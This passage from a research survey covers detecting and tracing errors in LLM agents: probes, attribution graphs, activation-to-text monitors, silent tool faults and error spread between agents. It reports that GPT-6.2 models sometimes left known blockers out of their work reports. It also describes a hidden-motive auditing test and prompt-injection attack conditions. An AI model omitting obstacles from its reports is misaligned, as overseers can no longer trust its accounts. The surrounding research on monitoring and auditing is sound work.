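| Test | Probe: AUROC | Semantic entropy: AUROC | Probe: recall at 10% false alarms | Semantic entropy: recall at 10% false alarms |
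|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.71 | 65% | 39% |
| Long medical answers | 0.87 | 0.60 | 65% | 26% |
| Trivia | 0.95 | 0.81 | 86% | 55% |
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.79 | 69% | 40% |

Small trainable adapters inside the model raised recall on long factual answers to 72%. The adapters can also change what the model writes, so the researchers added a training penalty to limit this.

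These recall figures are too low for a probe to work alone. Suppose an agent's report contains 100 names, of which 10 are invented. At 65% recall and 10% false alarms, the probe would flag six or seven invented names and nine real ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried making a model decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high. Reducing false answers substantially this way also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

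The probe's exact accuracy is uncertain because the labels contain errors. When the researchers planted 904 known errors in text from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the names they had left unchanged. The method also targets invented details rather than false connections between real ones, such as an order for a real product from the wrong supplier.

### Checking how the model computed a step

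A probe's score does not explain what went wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to detect errors from the way a model computes each step of a worked solution. They used Llama 3.1 8B and proceeded as follows:

1. In each layer, they replaced the part that widens and narrows the list of activations with a transcoder. This substitute learns to give nearly the same output with only a few active features, many of which people can interpret.
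2. For each reasoning step, they traced backwards from the logits to find the features and input tokens that contributed most. The result is a network of influences called an attribution graph.
3. They reduced each graph to a set of statistics, such as how many features were active and how strongly they affected the output.
4. They trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong.

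The tests covered arithmetic, school mathematics and true-or-false logic. The last column shows the false-alarm rate when the method catches 95% of the wrong steps.

| Task | Graph method: AUROC | Best other method: AUROC | Linear probe: AUROC | Graph method: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 37% |
| School mathematics | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 80% |
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 79% |

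The graph method did best on every task, but it hardly transferred between them. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on school mathematics, and one trained on school mathematics scored 0.55 on arithmetic. A single classifier can still cover several kinds of reasoning if its training data includes them. One trained on all three tasks scored 0.91 on arithmetic, 0.71 on school mathematics and 0.65 on logic.

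The graphs also helped repair some errors. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found 5 + 9 = 14, but then computed 7 × 14 = 98 instead of adding 7 first. The researchers found that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active in the last layer. When they set it to zero and ran the step again, the model computed 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer of 147. This is good evidence that the feature caused that error, although a few repaired examples do not establish a general method. Zhao and colleagues think the procedure takes too much computation for routine checking.

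Zhao and colleagues' linear probe did little better than chance on school mathematics, whereas Obeso and colleagues' probe reached 0.85 on mathematics problems with the same model. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues scored single steps, while Obeso and colleagues scored whole solutions. A probe that responds to difficult problems can do well on whole solutions without identifying the wrong step.

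### Wrong tool calls

For an agent, the most useful moment to detect an error is just before a tool call takes effect. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model handled 750 requests from a standard test of tool use, and the probes used the activations at the last token of the tool call. The errors included invented tools, missing inputs and plausible but wrong values. A format check would miss an error of the last type, such as an order for 1,510 units instead of 1,150.

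Most of the probes scored above 0.80, and those on 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on 8-billion-parameter models. The researchers compared the probes with perplexity, a measure of how little probability the model assigned to its own tokens. Perplexity scored an average of 0.62 on the smaller models and 0.80 on the larger ones, so the probes had a smaller advantage on the larger models.

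The probes also detected types of error absent from their training data. Many scored above 0.75 when trained on some types, such as wrong values and missing inputs, and tested on others, such as invented tools. However, each test involved few errors, because the researchers analysed only models that got more than 80% of the calls right. That leaves fewer than 150 errors per model and fewer than 45 in the test portion.

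Probes did worse in longer tasks. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They trained the probes on ordinary runs, then tested them on other ordinary runs and on three kinds of attack, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads.

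The study compared the probes with token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Entropy scored higher than the probe in all 12 combinations of model and condition. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5-14B under an attack called system override, where entropy scored 0.76 and the probe 0.43. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones. Most of the other differences were not statistically significant, so the study mainly shows that these probes had no reliable advantage over entropy.

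The two studies probably disagree largely because their designs differ. Yeats and colleagues used activations from the end of the finished call and found that middle to late layers worked best. Bhandari and Lingthep used only last-layer activations from just before the call began, so their probes had to predict an error that the model had not yet made. They also had only about 1,000 training examples in total for all three models.

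### Does a probe detect falsehood or uncertainty?

A probe that only measured uncertainty would add little, since software can calculate entropy directly from the logits. It would also miss confident mistakes. How a probe compares with entropy depends on the task. On short trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.92 and plain entropy scored 0.94. On long answers, the probe scored 0.85 and entropy 0.74. Entropy is probably less useful in long text because a model can be unsure how to phrase a fact without being unsure of the fact itself.

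In another, more informative experiment, they had one model read text written by a different model and applied a probe to the reader's activations. The probes, which had adapters, typically scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the reader's own text, so the signal cannot come only from the writer's uncertainty. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller readers had not learned the facts needed to check it.

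This suggests that a probe partly measures how well a statement fits what the reading model has learned. If so, it will tend to miss falsehoods that the model learned as facts. It is also unlikely to catch the retailer's 25% growth rate, because every step from the old sales table to that figure is correct. It might catch the 13% rate, since dividing by the wrong quarter is a mistake in the model's own reasoning. None of these studies tested probes separately on confident errors, so the probes' recall on the errors that entropy misses is unknown.

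### Translating activations into text

Probes detect only what researchers trained them to detect. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a more open-ended method. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow a close reconstruction, so the activations don't need labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this does not explicitly reward faithful explanations.

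The method has helped trace at least one content error. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. The Thai greetings that appeared in Claude's answers in 2025 looked much the same to users, but a wrong server setting caused them.

In a controlled test, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and had automated auditors look for it. Auditors with the explanations found it 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The explanations can also be false. One described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in it. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements, and tries to confirm them by other methods.

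Each explanation takes hundreds of tokens to write. At 200 tokens each, explaining one layer's activations at every token of a 100,000-token run would take 20 million tokens. The Jacobian lens needs less computation, using one matrix multiplication per layer to show which concepts the activations represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results in which an improved version more reliably identified intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

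Such tools matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on methods that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these methods reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

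The problem would be worse if agents exchanged activations instead of text, as some experimental systems do. The retailer's second agent would receive long lists of numbers instead of "15%". An auditor could not read the message, and a simple format check could not distinguish a wrong growth rate from a right one. Anyone investigating an error would have to save the lists and rely on probes or translations, which have the weaknesses described above.

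### What to store

Saving every activation takes a great deal of space. Consider a model with 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 numbers per token at 2 bytes each:

- One token takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes.
- A run of 100,000 tokens takes about 131 gigabytes.

Even this covers only one list per layer, while Ekka needs the output of every component within the layers. Collecting that much is practical because Ekka records a few short test runs rather than all of a system's traffic.

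For a long agent run, engineers have to choose what to keep:

| What the system saves | Size for 100,000 tokens | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, all tokens | 131 GB | Values inside each layer |
| One layer, all tokens | 1.6 GB | Where in the model an error began |
| Every fifth layer, last token of each of 50 tool calls | 13 MB | All the reasoning before each call |
| One 2-byte probe score per token | 0.2 MB | Any chance to apply a different probe later |

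Yeats and colleagues used the third pattern, though with one call per request. In the retailer's case, this pattern would save the activations from the end of the call that places the order for 1,130 units, but not those from earlier, when the model divided by the wrong quarter. Activation fingerprints are also small, but they are only useful for comparison with a replay.

Another option is to save the text and recompute the activations when someone needs them. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly has a model read the finished transcript of an agent's run, then uses a probe on that model's activations to estimate which step caused the failure. Recomputing with the original model loses little information about content errors, because the same model and text produce almost the same activations again. But it won't reproduce the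 effects of a one-off chip fault, since a healthy chip will compute the correct values the second time.

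## How agents respond to wrong tool results and lost context

An agent can place an order or delete a file because of one wrong number, and correcting the number later does not undo the action. Suppose a single agent handles the retailer's whole task and the database returns the old sales table. The error turns into an order as follows:

1. The model writes a tool call that asks for revenue in the last two quarters.
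2. The database returns $368,000 and $460,000. The call succeeds, so both figures join the context, the text that the model works from at every later step.
3. The model calculates growth of 25%, and this figure joins the context too.
4. The model writes a second tool call, which orders 1,250 units instead of 1,150.
5. The supplier confirms the order, and the program adds the confirmation.

The context now contains a growth rate, an order and a confirmation that all fit the wrong revenue figure, so an agent that rereads its work will find it consistent.

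To avoid the mistake, the agent has to get through four stages:

- **Noticing:** it recognises that 25% is suspiciously high or that the table is out of date.
- **Checking:** it looks for other evidence, for example by querying the sales records again.
- **Changing plan:** it holds back the order.
- **Recovering:** it orders 1,150 units.

A test that only counts completed tasks cannot show at which stage an agent failed.

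### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured separately whether agents noticed a fault, changed their plan and recovered. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In each faulty run, one tool call went wrong. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected parameter name. In the fourth, silent kind, the call succeeded, but the test software altered the result, for example by shifting a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list. It did this only once, so an agent that repeated the call would get the correct result.

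Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, excluding those where the planned fault never occurred. A separate model, which was not told whether there was a fault, classified whether the agent's next message treated the result as a problem. An agent counted as recovered if it left the files, bookings or accounts in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model.

| Tool result | Agent reported a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
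|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Rejected parameter name | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of all trials with an explicit error. They did so at almost identical rates for the three explicit faults, even though these faults require different responses, which suggests that agents mainly react to the error message.

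The 26.8% in the last row is a false-alarm rate, the share of working calls after which agents reported a problem. It excludes calls that returned a genuine error, such as a failed login. Some of the reports after a wrong value must therefore also be false alarms that coincided with a real fault. If false alarms are equally likely with and without a fault, agents noticed only about 44% of the wrong values.

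The false-alarm rate also limits how useful the agents' warnings are. If 100 out of 10,000 tool results were wrong, agents would flag 59 of them at these rates, along with about 2,650 correct results, so only about 2% of the warnings would be real.

Two fault-free runs of the same model reached the same end state only 63.3% of the time, so the recovery figures should also be compared with that baseline. By that comparison, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The recovery rate for wrong values was 60.4%, but Kraishan warns that this figure covers only changes to the environment. It misses the error when an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, because the account itself doesn't change.

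Agents that reported a problem recovered about as often (55.6%) as agents that didn't (55.7%), but these figures combine different kinds of faults. For the same kind of fault, agents that reported a problem recovered more often. Part of that difference came from some models noticing problems more often than others, so the study doesn't establish how much noticing itself helps.

### Reasoning models and reminders to check

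The six models formed three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with one model in each pair that reasoned at length before answering and one that did not. The reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the other models but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

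The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and too small to be reliable for DeepSeek. The study counts an agent as noticing a problem only if it mentions the problem, so the reasoning models may just have commented less. Three pairs are too few to show that reasoning makes agents less observant, but they provide no evidence that it makes them more careful with tool results.

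Kraishan then added a line to the two Claude models' instructions, asking the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. Reports of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%, so the line made no measurable difference.

According to Kraishan, models in an earlier study, *Tools Fail* (Sun et al., 2024), often accepted wrong results from a deliberately faulty calculator, but a short warning did help them detect the errors. Those models had to judge a single result on request, whereas Kraishan's agents had to spot the wrong value in the middle of a task. The type of value probably matters too, because a model can recalculate a sum itself but usually can't check a figure from a database without making another call.

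### Wrong answers from correct tables

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) studied whether agents make that extra call and what they do with the result. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, consists of questions about small tables. In one task, an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the test software changes the tool's reply to "Store A". The table stays correct, so the agent can find the mistake by looking at the rows.

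Each task has a clean version and a corrupted one. Some corruptions change a number, for example by scaling a total or reversing a sign. Others change what the number means, as when two labels are swapped or a column description is outdated.

The main test used 118 tasks and GPT-5.4-mini in three popular agent frameworks. The corrupted result lowered the share of correct answers from 99% to 67% in LangGraph, from 98% to 59% in smolagents and from 92% to 66% in AutoGen. These figures understate the effect because the agent never received a corrupted result in 14–26% of runs.

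Tao and Yin also compared three models on a smaller set of 34 numerical tasks and 24 tasks about labels and meanings. The table shows averages across the three frameworks. "Accepted unchecked" is the share of runs with a corrupted result in which the agent gave the wrong answer without looking for further evidence or pointing out a problem.

| Model and type of task | Correct, clean | Correct, corrupted | Accepted unchecked |
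|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, numerical | 99% | 49% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, numerical | 99% | 78% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, numerical | 86% | 53% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, labels and meanings | 100% | 65% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, labels and meanings | 94% | 85% | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, labels and meanings | 100% | 67% | 35% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the least accuracy, although all three models did about equally well on most of the clean tasks. High accuracy with working tools therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model handles a wrong result. None of the three is among the strongest models of late 2026, and the tables had at most 12 rows, which makes checking unusually easy.

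A check can catch an error only if it tests the part of the result that is wrong. In one task, the corrupted result gave the correct value, −0.145, but assigned it to the control group instead of the treatment group. Checking whether −0.145 was plausible would not have caught the error. The agent that answered correctly went back to the data rows and worked out which group the value belonged to.

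### A second attempt compared with an explicit check

Tao and Yin next tested whether telling an agent to verify its answer works better than simply running it again. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks, they compared one ordinary run with three methods that use two runs and treat the second run's answer as final.

| Method | What the second run receives | Correct with a corrupted result | Average time |
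|---|---|---|---|
| One run | – | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Ordinary second attempt | Only the task | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Explicit check | The first answer, with instructions to verify it | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Explicit check with checklist | As above, plus a list of things to check, such as units and labels | 97% | 40 seconds |

The ordinary second attempt did best mainly because the test software corrupted only one result per task. If the corruption happened in the first run, the second run received correct data whether or not the agent was trying to verify anything.

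The low score for the explicit check is also doubtful. When people graded a sample of 20 tasks, they marked all of the explicit check's answers correct, while the automatic scorer had accepted only 80%. The ordinary second attempt also scored 100% with the human graders, and a single run scored 80%. The human grades therefore support the advantage of two runs over one, but not the ranking of the two-run methods.

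A more controlled experiment supports this explanation. Tao and Yin took 24 questions about three public data sets and corrupted every copy of the answer in the first result, so the first attempt was always wrong. They then had the model either start again or review its earlier work, twice for each question. With correct data, all 48 fresh starts and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer, but with corrupted data none did.

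### When the check is wrong too

If the retailer's agent queries the database again, it will probably get the same outdated table, and the match will make the wrong figure look more reliable.

To study this, Tao and Yin had the software also corrupt later results, with a probability between 25% and 100% for each suitable result. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned corrupted data. In the other 23, at least one check had returned unaltered data, but the automatic analysis could confirm in only one case that this data contained the correct answer. The study therefore shows that agents adopt wrong answers after checking, but it provides almost no evidence that they reject correct answers they have seen.

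Recalculating a total from the original rows exposes an error in the calculation but not an error in the rows, because the new tool call relies on the same data. All the checks in ToxicBench went back to the same files, so the benchmark does not test the strongest kind of check, which uses an independent source. For the retailer, that would mean comparing the sales table with payment records from another system. Voting among several runs also fails to expose errors in the data if all the runs query the same faulty source.

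### Silent errors in e-commerce workflows

Business workflows are harder to check than a 12-row table. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from nine e-commerce workflows in use at a company, including product recommendation and summaries of live shopping streams, with inputs from production logs. They stopped each recorded workflow at a chosen value and prepared three versions of its history: one with the correct value, one with an explicit failure and one with a plausible wrong value. An agent then took over and could call any of the workflow's tools. Calling the affected tool again did not return the planted wrong value, so the agent could always recover.

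The benchmark has 167 such sets. The table shows the range of results across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| History given to the agent | Task solved | Agent noticed and acted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 72–83% | – |
| Explicit failure | 51–56% | 47–59% |
| Plausible wrong value | 28–40% | 21–34% |

Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded only about half as often as normal after a silent error. Agents noticed errors less often than in Kraishan's study, partly because Zhang and colleagues counted an error as noticed only if the agent both identified a problem and acted on it. The errors damaged the final result more because Zhang and colleagues chose values that later steps depended on and graded the answer, whereas Kraishan compared only the state of the environment.

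The absolute success rates are probably too low, because the AI judge that graded the answers accepted 69 in a sample of 100, while most human graders accepted 89. The same judge graded all three versions, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

At every stage, some agents went no further. The agent called the affected tool again in only 147 runs, about 9% of those with a silent error. That call returned the correct value 87 times and a different wrong value 60 times. Among the agents that noticed a problem, 66% of those that called the tool again solved the task, compared with 39% of those that did not.

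One agent recovered the correct values but still failed. The planted error had shifted the start and end times of a live stream by 140 seconds. When a later call failed for a different reason, the agent requested the times again, received the correct ones, and used them to fetch the right comments. But data on the stages of the stream was missing, so the agent assumed that the opening lasted ten minutes and picked the wrong comment.

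Another agent never questioned the error. The user was interested in finance, but the planted value changed the category of an article in his reading history from stocks to cats. The agent found videos about comedy and daily life in his other activity, took the lack of finance videos as confirmation that he liked pets, and suggested recommending canned cat food and litter.

Category errors like this reduced success the most. When the wrong category was too broad or too narrow, agents kept 18% of their normal success rate. They kept 61% when the error replaced a product or other item with a similar one. Agents noticed wrong numbers most often, in 34% of runs, but kept 30% of their normal success rate.

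Zhang and colleagues also tested a stronger reminder than Kraishan's single line. They told the agent to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and added a separate step for it to consider whether to verify the result. All three models tested noticed more errors and repeated more calls, and GLM-5.2 called the affected tool more than three times as often. But the share of solved tasks rose only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. A reminder can evidently get agents to look for errors, but they also have trouble using the corrected value properly.

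### Losing the reasons for earlier actions

An agent can also make mistakes because its context is missing information. This happened to Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, one of which had a bug that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning.

Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation, so at each step the model has access to the reasons for its earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic deletes the cache of a conversation's processed text after a period of inactivity. On 26 March, it released a change to reduce the cost of resuming sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software would delete old reasoning once, since the cached text had already expired.

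Because of the bug, the software repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the software deleted even the reasoning from the current task. This left a record of the agent's actions without the reasons for them. In the retailer's case, the model would see that it had ordered 1,150 units but not why it had chosen that number.

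Claude kept working and no error message appeared. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Some also reached their usage limits sooner, probably because the constant deletions prevented the cache from working.

The bug went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. It later had two models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

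This was an execution error in the agent's software, although the model ran correctly on the text it received. A replay would have exposed the bug only if the verifier had rebuilt the input from the full conversation.

### Obstacles missing from the final report

Agents sometimes leave known problems out of their reports. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the main finding that the two new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

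OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that in two tests the models more often failed to mention something that had blocked them, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

An omission like this makes an explicit error silent for the next reader. If the retailer's agent cannot open the sales file, estimates the growth rate and reports only "order placed", the person or agent that receives the report has no reason to check. The error message is still in the record of tool calls, so comparing the report with that record can reveal the error.

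### How errors add up over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, and the task succeeds only if all *n* steps do, the probability of success is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
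|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If each step is ten times less likely to fail, an agent can complete a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every error ruins the task, and both assumptions are doubtful.

Sinha and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that models made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes of their own, so their errors were not independent. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

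This effect can make the formula underestimate how often an agent finishes a run without a mistake. Suppose an agent gets 99.5% of steps right until its first mistake and 95% after that. It will complete 100 steps without a mistake 61% of the time. Its average accuracy over all steps is only about 98.5%, because errors cluster in the failed runs, and the formula would predict 22% from that average. The clustering also makes it harder for an agent to recover once a run has gone wrong.

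The second assumption leaves out recovery. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, agents kept on average 42% of their normal success rate after a silent error. If an agent that is 99% reliable at each step recovered from 42% of its mistakes, it would complete 100 steps about 56% of the time instead of 37%. This is a rough estimate, because each benchmark task contained a single planted error that the agent could fix by repeating a call.

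The formula also weights an error at step 3 the same as one at step 97. In the e-commerce tasks, agents noticed early errors more often than those in the middle. But they kept only 40% of their normal success rate after early errors, compared with 47% after late ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest the rate is lower after early errors because they can affect more steps. The difference is uncertain, since only 13 of the 167 errors came late.

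## How errors spread from agent to agent

An agent that hands over its work usually passes on a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Suppose the retailer adds a planner between the analyst, which reads the sales table, and the buyer, which places the order. If the database returns the old table again, the error can spread like this:

1. The analyst calculates growth of 25% and sends the figure to both the planner and the buyer.
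2. The planner writes that demand is rising fast and recommends ordering 1,250 units.
3. The buyer reads both messages, which agree, and places the order.
4. The buyer reports a large order "in response to strong demand". The next time the analyst runs, this report is part of its input and looks like further evidence of growth.

The buyer's two apparent sources both depend on the same table. The planner's message mentions neither the growth rate nor the table, so the buyer can't check the recommendation without querying the database. By the fourth step, the mistake has returned to the analyst and looks like confirmation.

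Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use "conformity bias" to mean agents' tendency to reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. They also warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs. A reviewer that runs the same model as the analyst may therefore miss the analyst's mistake.

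### Chains, coordinators and other arrangements

The path of an error depends on which agents read which messages.

| Arrangement | How an error travels | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes it to the next | Any later agent can correct it, if it still has the evidence |
| Parallel agents | Each agent works alone, and a final step combines the answers | Correct answers can outweigh a wrong one, unless all agents share the error |
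| Debate | Agents read each other's answers and revise their own | An agent can object, but can also give up a correct answer |
| Central coordinator | All messages go through one agent | The coordinator can stop a worker's error, but its own errors reach everyone |
| Feedback loop | Later results return to earlier agents | Each round is a chance to correct the error or to repeat it |

A coordinator's errors spread much further than a worker's. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions and measured how many agents then repeated or relied on it. When the notice started with the coordinator, every agent did so in both the LangGraph and CrewAI frameworks. When it started with a worker, only 9.7% did in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

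Whether several agents receive the error at once matters even more. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in questions that require information from several documents. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements: the five in the table and a mesh, in which agents exchange messages directly. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the agents' shared input, and by about 2 to 4 points when it was in only one agent's input.

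The loss of accuracy also depended on how the agents were arranged. With Qwen2.5-14B, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a feedback arrangement. These figures come from one fairly weak model, so they don't establish that feedback is generally safer.

### Adding up the paths

REPA, a model by Yu and colleagues, uses measurements of individual agents to predict how strongly an error will affect a system's final output. The researchers run each task twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevant content.

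REPA describes each agent with two equations:

x_in = A · f

x_out = M · x_in

Here *f* lists the errors that reach the agent from the original source or from other agents' messages. *A* determines how much of each error enters the agent's combined input, and *M* determines how much of the input error the agent passes on. Both are matrices because there are four kinds of error, and one kind can lead to another.

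With a single kind of error, ordinary numbers are enough. Suppose an error of size 1 reaches the analyst, which passes on 0.8. The planner passes on 0.7 of that, or 0.56. The buyer averages the two messages and passes on 0.9 of the result:

0.9 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.56) = 0.61.

The same total comes from following each path separately:

| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst → buyer | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
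| Analyst → planner → buyer | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Both | | 0.61 |

For a system of any size, the sum is

y = C (I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ) M B z.

The source error is *z*, and *B* shows which agents receive it directly. *W* represents one handoff, including what the receiving agent does with the message, so *W*² represents paths with two handoffs, and so on up to *L* handoffs, the length of the longest path. *C* picks out the final agent's output. In a feedback loop, REPA treats each call to an agent as a separate agent, so the sum always ends.

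Each agent in the example reduces the error, but the total error could still grow. If the buyer gave each message full weight, as if the planner had independently confirmed the analyst's figure, the total would be 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.56) = 1.22.

By the same formula, an error does more damage when several agents share it. Suppose three parallel agents each pass on 0.8 of an error, and the final agent averages their answers and passes on 0.9. If one agent's input contains an error, 0.9 × 0.8 / 3 = 0.24 of it reaches the final answer. If all three agents receive the same error, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of it does.

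### How well REPA predicts

Yu and colleagues estimated *A* and *M* on one set of questions and made predictions for another. They then ranked the test conditions by predicted and by measured effect. Across the three models, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. Direct regression, which predicts the final error from the source error without accounting for the agents in between, reached 0.47.

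REPA predicted the size of the effect only slightly better than direct regression did, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It is therefore more useful for finding the most vulnerable arrangement than for estimating how much damage an error will do.

The same pattern appeared on ErrPropBench-10, the researchers' benchmark of 1,500 questions from ten sources, seven of them single subjects such as DNA and blockchain. Rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For photosynthesis, REPA ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its predictions of size were off by 0.39 on average.

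The model that scored the differences also received labels describing the planted errors. It was instructed not to use them as evidence, but they may still have influenced the scores.

Yu and colleagues also used a related calculation to choose which agent to repair. They disabled one or two agents in each system and restored only one. The calculation selects the agent whose decline is least explained by the agents upstream of it. Restoring that agent raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of the undamaged systems. But a disabled agent wrote a placeholder message that no answer was available, which is much easier to recognise than a plausible wrong number.

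In another test, without planted faults, a single agent selected by REPA received retrieved documents. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than without documents, and the systems used 16% more tokens.

REPA's linear form leaves out several things that real agents do:

- **Rejecting large errors.** An agent may accept growth of 25% but question growth of 250%. In a linear model, a larger error always has a proportionally larger effect.
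- **Comparing messages.** One message may make an agent doubt another. REPA's coefficients can't be negative, so no message can cancel an error in another.
- **Making new mistakes.** If the source error is zero, the model predicts no error at the end.

### How repetition persuades an agent

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a single false claim over several rounds of messages. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*, meaning that it states the claim or relies on it. The probability for the next round is

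sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))].

The first part covers an agent that has already adopted the claim and drops it with probability δ, and the second covers an agent that has not adopted it. The product runs over all agents *j* whose messages agent *i* reads, and β is the probability that agent *i* adopts the claim because of a single message carrying it. The expression in square brackets is therefore the probability that at least one message leads agent *i* to adopt the claim.

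In a mesh of five agents, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. One message containing the claim would persuade an agent 37% of the time, two would do so 60% of the time (1 − 0.63²), and four 84% of the time. The model treats repetitions as separate attempts, even if they all originally come from one source.

A claim that starts with few agents will grow at first if βρ(A) > δ, where *A* is a table of ones and zeros that records which agents read which others' messages, and ρ(A) is the size of its largest eigenvalue. ρ(A) is 4 for a mesh of five agents and 2 for a coordinator with four workers. It is 0 for a one-way chain, because no message returns to an earlier agent. Yet in the test of a five-agent chain, the claim had reached 92% of the agents by the end. A claim can therefore spread widely even when the criterion is not met, because the criterion only indicates whether the claim can keep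 reinforcing itself.

Xie and colleagues estimated δ using a random codeword and counted an agent as having adopted it if its output contained the codeword. The agents had no reason to reject a meaningless string, so the near-zero estimates do not show that agents hardly ever correct an error.

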